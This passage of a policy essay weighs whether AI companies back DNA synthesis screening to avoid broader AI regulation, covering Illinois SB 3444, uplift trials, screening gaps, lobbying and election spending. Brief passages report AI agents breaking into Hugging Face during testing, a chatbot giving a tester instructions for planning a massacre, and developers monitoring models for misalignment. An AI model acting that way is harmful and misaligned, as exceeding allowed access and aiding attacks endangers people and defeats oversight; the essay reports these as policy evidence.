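| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | $1.2 billion | 3% |

New York's maximum fine would equal about 40 minutes of the developer's revenue, and the EU's would equal 11 days. The EU maximum would also equal three-quarters of the value of the 2024 US DNA synthesis market, which Hovde and colleagues put at $1.6 billion. Under the screening bill, a DNA supplier could be fined up to $750,000. That maximum is 7.5 percent of revenue for a supplier that takes in $10 million, a thousand times the share that New York could take from the AI developer.

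These figures support one part of the diversion view, that an AI executive can back screening without risking any of the company's money. They also make fear of fines a poor explanation for opposing laws like New York's. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures cited in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). That lobbying covered many subjects, but it cost more than 16 times New York's maximum fine. A large company that endorses such a law therefore also risks little in fines.

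A frontier AI law can cost a developer much more than the maximum fine. Delay may be the largest routine expense. If holding back a model for a month cost this developer 1 percent of its annual revenue, it would lose $400 million, far more than any American fine in the table. Disclosure can also help competitors and embarrass the company, and compliance takes staff time. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, give monthly updates to those who report concerns, brief directors every quarter and, from 2028, pay for annual audits.

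Lawsuits could cost companies more than any of this. If a model helped someone carry out a biological attack, victims' families could seek damages from its developer for thousands of deaths. In early 2026, an Illinois bill offered AI developers protection from such lawsuits.

### Illinois SB 3444 and the liability shield

On February 4, 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly. The bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing power. It protected them from liability for "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either the model causing or materially enabling someone to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,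 or an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer qualified for the liability shield if it

- had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- had published a report on the model's test results when it was released.

The protocol had to summarize how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would cause concern and how it would respond. The developer chose the tests and thresholds. It could skip both documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risk would differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated.

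A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, including for biological risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the Code, so they could probably have obtained the shield without doing much new.

The shield would have mattered most in cases of negligence. Suppose a developer carelessly overlooked a dangerous capability, and its chatbot helped someone make a virus that killed 200 people. Victims can ordinarily seek damages by proving that a company was careless, but under SB 3444 they would have had to prove that the developer was reckless or intended the harm. The bill would also, strangely, have given developers more protection against claims over larger disasters. If the same attack had killed 50 people and injured nobody else, it would not have met the casualty threshold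 for critical harm, and the developer could have been liable for negligence.

Two specialists in AI liability criticized SB 3444 in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind, so the bill was "setting the bar very low." Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in return for weak requirements.

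OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, argued for a federal framework rather than a patchwork of state requirements, Tolomia reported. The bill suited that aim because it would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. An OpenAI spokesperson said that approaches like the bill's would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the sponsor described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI."

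There are reasonable arguments for some kind of liability shield. The attacker is chiefly to blame for an attack, and unlimited liability for other people's crimes could discourage companies from releasing useful models. A shield can also reward companies for disclosing risks and letting the government test their models. But a shield could serve these aims without protecting negligent developers, and SB 3444 did not require anyone to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate.

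Anthropic announced its opposition in mid-April, although the bill offered it legal protection against the most expensive lawsuits it could face. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should not give companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children. This was consistent with its 2024 view that a developer should share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic may also have expected an advantage over its competitors, because a company that thinks it is more careful than they are has less to fear from liability.

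In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that OpenAI does "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said the company had backed the bill because it helped coordinate safety rules and bring state and national standards together. Some people had mistaken OpenAI's earlier silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 made publishing protocols and reports a condition of the liability shield, not a separate requirement, and the provisions on the EU Code and federal testing were other ways to meet that condition. OpenAI could sincerely have liked the standards and paid too little attention to the rest of the bill, but without the shield, developers would have had almost no reason to comply.

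Transformer reported that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 (originally SB 3261) at the same time. It suggested that the company might have become more aware of the danger, or that Chris Lehane might simply have been "reading the room." The public criticism of SB 3444 makes the second explanation plausible. OpenAI's later conduct doesn't show which explanation is right. In September, the company appears to have backed California's SB 813, which as introduced gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits, though legislators may have since changed that provision.

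The full Senate never voted on SB 3444. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records three extensions of the committee deadline before the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. SB 315 became law in July.

For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's record closely matched the diversion view. It was supporting a bill that would have reduced its own legal responsibility for biological attacks, and in June its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the letter asking Congress to give DNA suppliers more legal responsibility. But by the time he signed, OpenAI had disavowed the bill's liability shield and endorsed outside audits of its own safety work.

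### Duties to test models for biological risk

A company that accepts a legal duty to test its models for biological risk agrees to regulation that it must pay for. Two Senate proposals could have shown which companies would accept such a duty. In 2024, a bipartisan group led by Mitt Romney proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models to guard against biological and other mass-casualty threats. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed a federal program to evaluate advanced AI systems. The leading developers' positions on both proposals are unclear, and because neither came close to passing, a company's silence would reveal little about its views.

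The companies' positions on other laws are better evidence of whether they accept rules that bind them. Anthropic has done so most clearly, supporting both SB 53 and SB 315, although in 2024 it objected to penalizing companies for inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred.

OpenAI later accepted such duties. It endorsed SB 315, apparently the first time it had backed a state bill with outside audits, according to Transformer. In its June blueprint, OpenAI went further and asked Congress to require tests for biological risk. The blueprint's protections for developers would limit the burden, but OpenAI would still have to pay for tests and audits itself.

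The main evidence that Google, Microsoft and xAI accept binding biological rules is that they signed the EU's Code of Practice, but this is weaker evidence because the AI Act bound them whether or not they signed. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that it doesn't accept such rules, though it may have objected to the Code's methods rather than to biological risk testing itself.

On this evidence, Anthropic supports biological rules even when it would have to pay itself, and OpenAI has done so since May 2026, so it is wrong to claim that AI companies in general support such rules only when someone else pays. The claim could still be true of Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have not yet had to take a clear public position on a comparable American bill.

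### What voluntary safeguards show

Companies also spend money on biological safety without any law requiring it. Anthropic, for example, switches some users with biology questions to weaker models, which may drive customers to competitors. In May 2026, Transformer noted a federal announcement that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let the government test models before release. The announcement later disappeared from the website of CAISI, the federal testing office, apparently during a dispute over which agency should do the testing.

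Such voluntary measures are better evidence of concern about biological attacks than a signature on a letter, because the company bears a cost, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a law. A company can choose how strict its own safeguards are and relax them when a competitor gains ground, and outsiders may not find out. It also has selfish reasons to adopt them, such as avoiding lawsuits and scandal. Under SB 3444, a voluntary agreement on federal testing could also have helped a developer qualify for immunity.

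A company that supports a legal duty accepts that, if the law passes, it can't drop the duty when it becomes inconvenient, and a public authority can punish it for failing to comply. The support is most convincing when the duty goes beyond what the company already does. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalize existing practices, so its endorsement showed that it was willing to be held to those practices, but not necessarily to do more.

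AI developers with expensive safeguards have the same incentive to want a mandate as large DNA suppliers do, and Anthropic used a similar argument to support SB 53. The incentive is growing as rival models improve. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese models now match leading Western ones on tests of potentially dangerous biological knowledge but have much weaker safeguards.

A developer might oppose a law requiring the safeguards it already has, because it fears officials will write bad technical standards or lock in methods that need to change. It could show that this is its real reason by proposing a binding duty it would accept, as Anthropic did in 2024 and OpenAI did in 2026.

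## Whether DNA screening is enough without duties on AI developers

AI companies could more easily defend their resistance to legal duties if DNA screening alone removed most of the danger. That depends on how much AI models help someone trying to make a biological weapon, how many dangerous orders suppliers would stop, and whether legislators are worried only about biological risks.

### The laboratory trial

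The most direct evidence of uplift comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants got no training beyond laboratory safety and a four-hour introduction to chatbots.

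Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That isn't strong evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled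 it, though a benefit was more likely. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

The researchers supplied the materials, including the DNA, so the trial didn't test DNA screening. It shows roughly how beginners do once they have what they need, and most failed. Even those who succeeded had done separate, partly simplified tasks, which is easier than running a whole project alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several large AI developers, helped fund the trial, but Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design.

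AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent and novices with AI 28 percent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own, so the novices fell well short of what the models could do.

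One explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory results is that beginners lack manual skill, which text can't easily teach. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong."

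*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, supports the second explanation. It draws on chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one of the tasks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for that task, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 percent. Many of the others failed at planning, where a model should be most useful.

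Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better advice on one step may not lead to many more people finishing the whole process. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence against claims that chatbots had already made virus-making easy by mid-2025, but it can't show that the risk from AI is small now.

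### What developers report about newer models

Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new release. Anthropic sorts its models' chemical and biological abilities into two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model, a model at CB-1 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons.

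In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." In July, it also treated Opus 5 as a CB-1 model. Anthropic thought the smaller Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but it was uncertain about this.

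OpenAI says its models were approaching its "High" threshold for biology in June 2025, so it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing. TokenFeed reports that the company later treated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, as High in biology and chemistry, the first in its line to reach that level.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that a beginner could use their models to make a weapon. A company can take such precautions without having shown that a beginner could do this. Anthropic's CB-1 findings are therefore compatible with a trial that found no significant benefit, especially since the trial used older models.

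Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors is more direct and concerns people the trial didn't study. A trained biologist can spot an AI model's wrong answer and ask a better question. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, writes that Anthropic's research shows PhD-level biologists do better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI help, and that the improvement grows with each generation of models.

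These findings come from companies that want to sell the models they are judging. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outsiders and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5 came out.

If legislators relied on screening alone, they would depend on voluntary reports for much of this information. A DNA supplier can see what a customer ordered but not how much an AI model contributed to the plan, and only the developer can give anyone access to a model before its release. Even people who think screening is enough today would need to know when it stopped being enough. This is a good argument for requiring developers to test models and report the results, but a weaker one for letting the government block releases.

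### How much of the DNA market screening covers

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Yet ChinaTalk reports that companies with about 80 percent of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. Both figures can be right, because the largest suppliers make most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without advertising it. The Institute for Progress set its target at 80 percent of suppliers, which the market may be far from reaching even though it has already reached about that share of capacity.

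A US DNA screening mandate would also affect foreign suppliers, which would have to screen orders to keep selling to American buyers. Those buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

Other governments would have to deal with much of the rest. China has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers but no national screening policy, although some of its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium and say they screen. India has no national policy either. The EU is considering a law that would make screening compulsory, with penalties of up to 5 percent of a supplier's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to pass in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries described little or no screening by their suppliers.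 Zakaria and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to missing rules, cost and unclear guidance rather than opposition.

The new U.S. federal policy, NSTM-6, applies only to buyers who receive federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That share roughly indicates how much legitimate work falls outside the policy, but not how much risk does, since an attacker doesn't have to belong to a research program.

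Benchtop synthesizers are another gap, though probably a modest one for now. ChinaTalk says they can weaken screening but are "not yet magic pathogen printers." NTI wants Congress to apply verified screening to everyone who makes or sells them, regardless of the buyer.

Screening can also fail at companies that do it. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which nearly all the suppliers, including most of the consortium members tested, shipped material to a fictitious customer that should have aroused suspicion. Membership in a voluntary program is weak evidence of good screening, so NIST's planned tests of suppliers are important.

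Most of these gaps don't by themselves justify duties on AI developers, and supporters of the targeting view can fairly argue for improving screening instead. Congress could extend the rules to private buyers, NIST could test suppliers, and foreign governments could pass their own laws. But those reforms will take years, and some countries may never adopt them.

### AI-designed proteins

AI can also make screening harder. A 2025 *Science* study led by Microsoft showed that freely available AI design software could produce variants of dangerous proteins that suppliers' screening tools did not reliably detect. The researchers developed software patches that improved detection, according to WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening*. Zakaria and colleagues write that major suppliers updated their methods, but that later tests found some tools performed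 better than others.

DNA screening can adapt as long as someone keeps looking for weaknesses and DNA suppliers install the fixes. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules built around fixed lists of sequences may quickly become obsolete. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

Scientists disagree about how urgent this is. Martin Pacesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, worries that someone could in theory use AI to design deadly toxins that would be almost undetectable. But a 2025 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found substantial barriers to using AI to design a pandemic pathogen from scratch, WinBuzzer also notes. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have already used AI to help design complete working genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.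 Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect bacteria. This falls well short of designing a virus that spreads between people, but it suggests that the barriers are getting lower.

Broad frontier AI laws might not help much here either. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively small model trained on biological data can do this kind of design work. Such a model would probably fall below the computing thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and a university may have built it. The laws that companies such as OpenAI and Google opposed in 2024 were not aimed at these small models, so their opposition did little to keep such models unregulated.

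### Relman's argument and the reply from open models

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, accepts that screening may sometimes fail and wants further safeguards for when it does. In remarks quoted by WinBuzzer, he said AI companies "are going to have to step up" and supply them.

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an AI company hired Relman to test a chatbot before its release, and that in the summer of 2025 the chatbot gave him instructions for planning a massacre. Relman's alarm doesn't prove that a beginner could have carried out the plan. But the company could still change the model before releasing it, while no DNA supplier would have known about the conversation.

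Some of the strongest supporters of mandatory screening agree with Relman that it isn't enough. Wormuth, who signed the June letter, writes that screening is "not the only guardrail we should rely on." She wants several layers of defense, including "managed access," which generally means reserving the riskiest tools for vetted users. RAND also warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon.

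The main reply to Relman is that controls on AI models fail once good open models are available. If one company's chatbot refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can switch to an open model and run it without safety filters, but will still need DNA. American law also has more influence over foreign DNA suppliers, which want American customers, than over foreign developers who give their models away.

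How much model safeguards add to screening depends on how many attempts screening already stops and whether attackers can switch to an open model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that screening stops 80 of 100 serious attempts and safeguards would stop half of the other 20, leaving 10. If most attackers can switch to an open model, the safeguards might stop only 2 of the 20, leaving 18. If screening instead stopped 95 attempts, safeguards that caught half of the rest would prevent only two or three more. Even those could be worth preventing, given the harm one pandemic would do. The example assumes that someone who gets past one defense is no more likely than anyone else to get past the other. That probably overstates how well the two defenses work together, since a skilled attacker may be good at evading both.

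The open-model reply is therefore a strong argument against relying mainly on chatbot refusals. It is less convincing against a duty to test models before release, which is the last point where anyone controls the model, because developers can't take back weights they have published. The EU already requires such testing from developers of the most advanced open models. A testing law would still do little about foreign developers beyond its reach, and its benefit might last only until a comparable model appeared elsewhere.

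OpenAI and Anthropic act as though DNA screening is not enough. Together they have committed up to £200 million to a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The British government is adding £100 million, and Google DeepMind has agreed to work with the lab. These commitments show that the companies see a role for AI developers in biosecurity, but because they are voluntary, they don't show that the companies would accept a legal duty.

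### Harms that involve no DNA

DNA screening addresses only some of the catastrophic harms that frontier AI laws cover. Even among CBRN weapons, it does nothing about chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Anthropic's CB-1 level covers both chemical and biological weapons, so part of the danger the company describes would remain even if every DNA supplier screened perfectly.

Cyberattacks are the clearest example of a harm that DNA screening cannot prevent, because an attacker may need only software and a network connection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI applies that level to models that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given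 only a broad goal.

A DNA supplier also cannot see whether a developer is losing control of a model. In its system cards, Anthropic assesses whether a model might act against its developer's intentions and how far it could automate AI research. It judged the risk of such actions very low for Opus 5 and found that the model did not cross its threshold for automating research. OpenAI says it monitors Astra for risky actions and misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), even during training and evaluation. If something goes wrong at that stage, the developer may be the only one able to notice.

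Supporters of the targeting view could answer that each harm needs its own downstream defense. For example, software companies can fix flaws, and banks and power companies can protect their networks. Those measures are worth having, but DNA screening does not provide them, and the letter's signatories did not propose them. There is also no obvious downstream defense against a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

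A company that opposes a broad AI law therefore can't justify its opposition with DNA screening alone. SB 1047 covered large cyberattacks and crimes by poorly supervised AI systems as well as biological weapons, so even flawless screening would not have addressed most of the harms in the bill. The company would need to argue that existing law already deals with those other harms, that the bill's methods wouldn't work, or that its burdens were too great. Anthropic made objections of this kind in 2024 and proposed duties it would accept instead, whereas OpenAI's letter offered no binding alternative for any of the harms.

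## Whether support for biosecurity rules displaces broader regulation

DNA screening doesn't address cyberattacks or AI systems that escape control, but a screening bill could still delay a frontier AI law if it satisfied legislators who would otherwise have regulated AI developers. The diversion view depends on this happening, or on companies trying to make it happen. Screening costs AI companies little, so they could have supported it for this purpose, but the low cost isn't evidence that they did.

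### What displacement would look like

Better evidence would be any of the following:

- a company that opposes an AI bill and offers DNA screening as an alternative;
- legislators who drop duties on AI developers in return for a screening law, or for companies' help in passing one;
- a company that promotes screening when an AI bill is close to passing and loses interest once the threat has gone.

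OpenAI could have offered DNA screening as an alternative when it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. In its letter, it suggested other work for California and praised three federal bills, but neither the work nor the bills concerned DNA screening. Anthropic proposed a different set of duties for AI developers as its alternative to SB 1047. Dean Ball came closer to proposing screening as a substitute when he attacked SB 1047 and praised the federal screening framework in the same post, but he worked for a research center, not an AI company.

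California removed the requirement for outside audits of developers from SB 53, and New York cut the RAISE Act's fines. But both states agreed to these changes in 2025, before Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 and months before the executives signed their letter. The California committee's staff attributed the SB 53 cuts to opponents' concerns, not to a deal over DNA screening. A company could have privately promised to support screening, but nobody has published evidence of such a promise.

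### What lobbying disclosures show

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they lobbied on. In principle, these reports could show whether a company worked harder on DNA screening or on AI bills.

Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying from January to March. It listed bills on chip exports and children's online safety, among others, but not S. 3741. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, the quarter in which Dario Amodei signed the letter, lists more than a dozen bills on subjects from military AI to job losses. It does not list S. 3741 or the Great American AI Act, which was then only a draft. Lobbying on either proposal could fall under the report's entry for "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards."

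OpenAI has disclosed less. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and broad topics such as copyright and cybersecurity, but names no bills. Its topics for early 2026 were much the same, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the company. The July to September report was a little more informative. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, says OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, AI safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

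Larger companies spend more on lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million. Meta lobbied on subjects including online child safety, privacy and AI transparency. The article does not mention DNA screening in its account of any of these companies' filings.

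PolicySoup reports that sponsors introduced H.R. 10197 on August 31, so the bill could not have appeared in reports for the first half of the year. UA.News mentions neither screening bill in its summary of the third-quarter reports, but the summary covers only some of the subjects. California's AB 1864 would not appear in any of these filings because the federal form covers only Congress and federal agencies.

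The forms have serious limits as evidence:

- Each company gives one total for all its lobbying. If Anthropic had spent $10,000 on screening and $500,000 on preemption, its report could look exactly the same as if it had done the reverse.
- A company does not have to say which side it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a subject's appearance in a filing does not establish support or opposition.
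- Trade associations file separately. According to Issue One (2026), TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter. A developer's own report won't show how its membership dues helped to pay for this.
- The form names a company's lobbyists, and Amodei is not among the seven whom Anthropic listed. Readers would learn nothing from it about the open letter he signed.

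A company that wanted Congress to pass a screening law instead of an AI law would have good reason to lobby on S. 3741. Anthropic's lobbying reports contain no clear sign that it did. This is slight evidence against displacement, but it also raises the possibility that Anthropic did little for the federal mandate beyond lending Amodei's name. OpenAI's reports are too vague to support either conclusion.

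### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending is clearer evidence of what some people in the AI industry wanted. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates.

The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It favors light federal regulation and candidates who want a single national framework for AI. It says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Its main opponent, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*) and another $20 million in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations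 in Congress*).

Company donations and personal donations are easy to confuse, so the table separates them.

| Donor | Donation | Whose money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna | $25 million to Leading the Future | Personal |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | $12.5 million each to Leading the Future in 2025 | Attributed to the founders |
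| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 to Leading the Future, through a separate entity | Company |
| Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action in two gifts, February and July 2026 | Company |
| Anthropic employees | Up to $5,000 each per year to AnthroPAC, formed in April 2026 | Personal |

Anthropic's $40 million is about seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The Brockmans' $25 million is more than six times OpenAI's lobbying total for the same period. The couple's political giving totaled $50 million, most of it for Republican campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Their giving is not OpenAI's spending, though OpenAI's president has an interest in the company's success.

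Meta also set up its own super PACs in 2025 to influence state elections, including one for California. State legislatures have passed the frontier AI laws, so these committees could affect such laws without being involved in DNA screening.

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Fortune (2026) reported that his AI legislation had angered the group. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of the spending to support him depend on which groups they include. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives $15 million from Public First, while AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives $19.26 million from committees with ties to Anthropic. Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher,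 by 39.1 percent to 35.0.

Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by roughly two to one, so his loss doesn't prove that the super PAC's money defeated him. The campaign could still discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI laws, as Bores warned before the vote, because they now know that doing so could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. He was later more hopeful, telling The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

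This campaign is good evidence that some AI investors and a senior OpenAI executive wanted to weaken support for state AI laws, but it offers little evidence that support for biosecurity rules displaces broader regulation. Leading the Future targeted the author of an AI law directly and didn't need a biosecurity bill to do it. The campaign's backers also overlap very little with the signatories that the Foundation for American Innovation published on June 4, who don't include Brockman, Andreessen or Horowitz.

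OpenAI comes closest to connecting the two, since its chief executive signed the letter while its president, Greg Brockman, was paying for the campaign against supporters of stricter AI laws. But the company itself had endorsed Illinois's audit law in May, a month before Bores lost. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a September New York Times report that Brockman later withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

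Anthropic gave money to a group that campaigns for the regulation the company is supposedly trying to avoid, which is even harder to reconcile with the diversion view. Critics have instead revived the accusation that Anthropic wants rules that hold back its competitors. That may be a reason to distrust its proposals, but it doesn't suggest that the company uses its support for DNA screening to avoid regulation altogether.

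NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won in November, many of them in safe seats, and that 10 of the 17 backed by Public First also won. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. UA.News reported in *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* that a major dispute between the AI committees was whether federal rules should override state ones. A law on DNA suppliers would not settle that dispute, which concerns the duties of AI developers.

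### The timing of the letter

The letter appeared late on June 3, 2026, and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act the next day. Someone who holds the diversion view could suspect that the executives wanted a popular biosecurity proposal in the news just as Congress began considering rules for their own companies.

The coincidence is weak evidence because there were several other AI policy events that week. On June 2, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, and OpenAI published its blueprint for a national law. The Revolving Door Project notes that Altman was also due to meet administration officials and lawmakers from both parties. The letter's timing would have looked suspicious in other weeks too. In mid-April, it would have coincided with the dispute over the Illinois liability shield, and in late July with the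 introduction of the FRONTIER Act.

Both proposals also had a longer history. S. 3741 was already four months old, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) called the Obernolte-Trahan draft "long-expected." The letter's organizers had an ordinary reason to hurry, since they wanted Congress to act before its session ended.

It is also unclear why OpenAI would have wanted to distract attention from the draft, which it viewed favorably and which included the preemption it had been requesting since 2025. A more plausible suspicion is that the letter made AI executives look responsible while Congress was deciding whether to give them preemption. Messages between the organizers and the companies about the choice of date could support that suspicion, as could notes from a meeting in which an executive linked the two proposals, but nobody has published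 any such document.

The companies' behavior over several months is more useful evidence than their behavior in a single week. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory federal AI rules and, on the same day, backed California bills that apparently included AB 1864, on DNA screening, and two on outside checks of AI developers. A company using DNA screening as a substitute for rules on AI developers would be expected to promote screening alone, but OpenAI was promoting both. By then it was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, so its conduct in September may not show what it intended in June.

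### AI laws that advanced at the same time

Legislators remained interested in regulating AI developers after the letter. In July, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with a maximum daily penalty ten times the one in their June draft. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it already has more than two dozen members and plans to help write AI bills. Trahan was meanwhile revising the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws in force.

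The two federal screening bills made no faster progress, and neither has passed. Because they have moved so little, they are unlikely to have used much of the time Congress had for AI.

AI laws might still have advanced further without the letter. Public concern about AI grew during 2026 because of data centers and a series of AI-enabled hacks, NDTV Profit reported, and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. That concern could have hidden a small displacement effect. A researcher could test for one by comparing legislators with similar records on AI and checking whether those who sponsored screening bills later did less to regulate developers.

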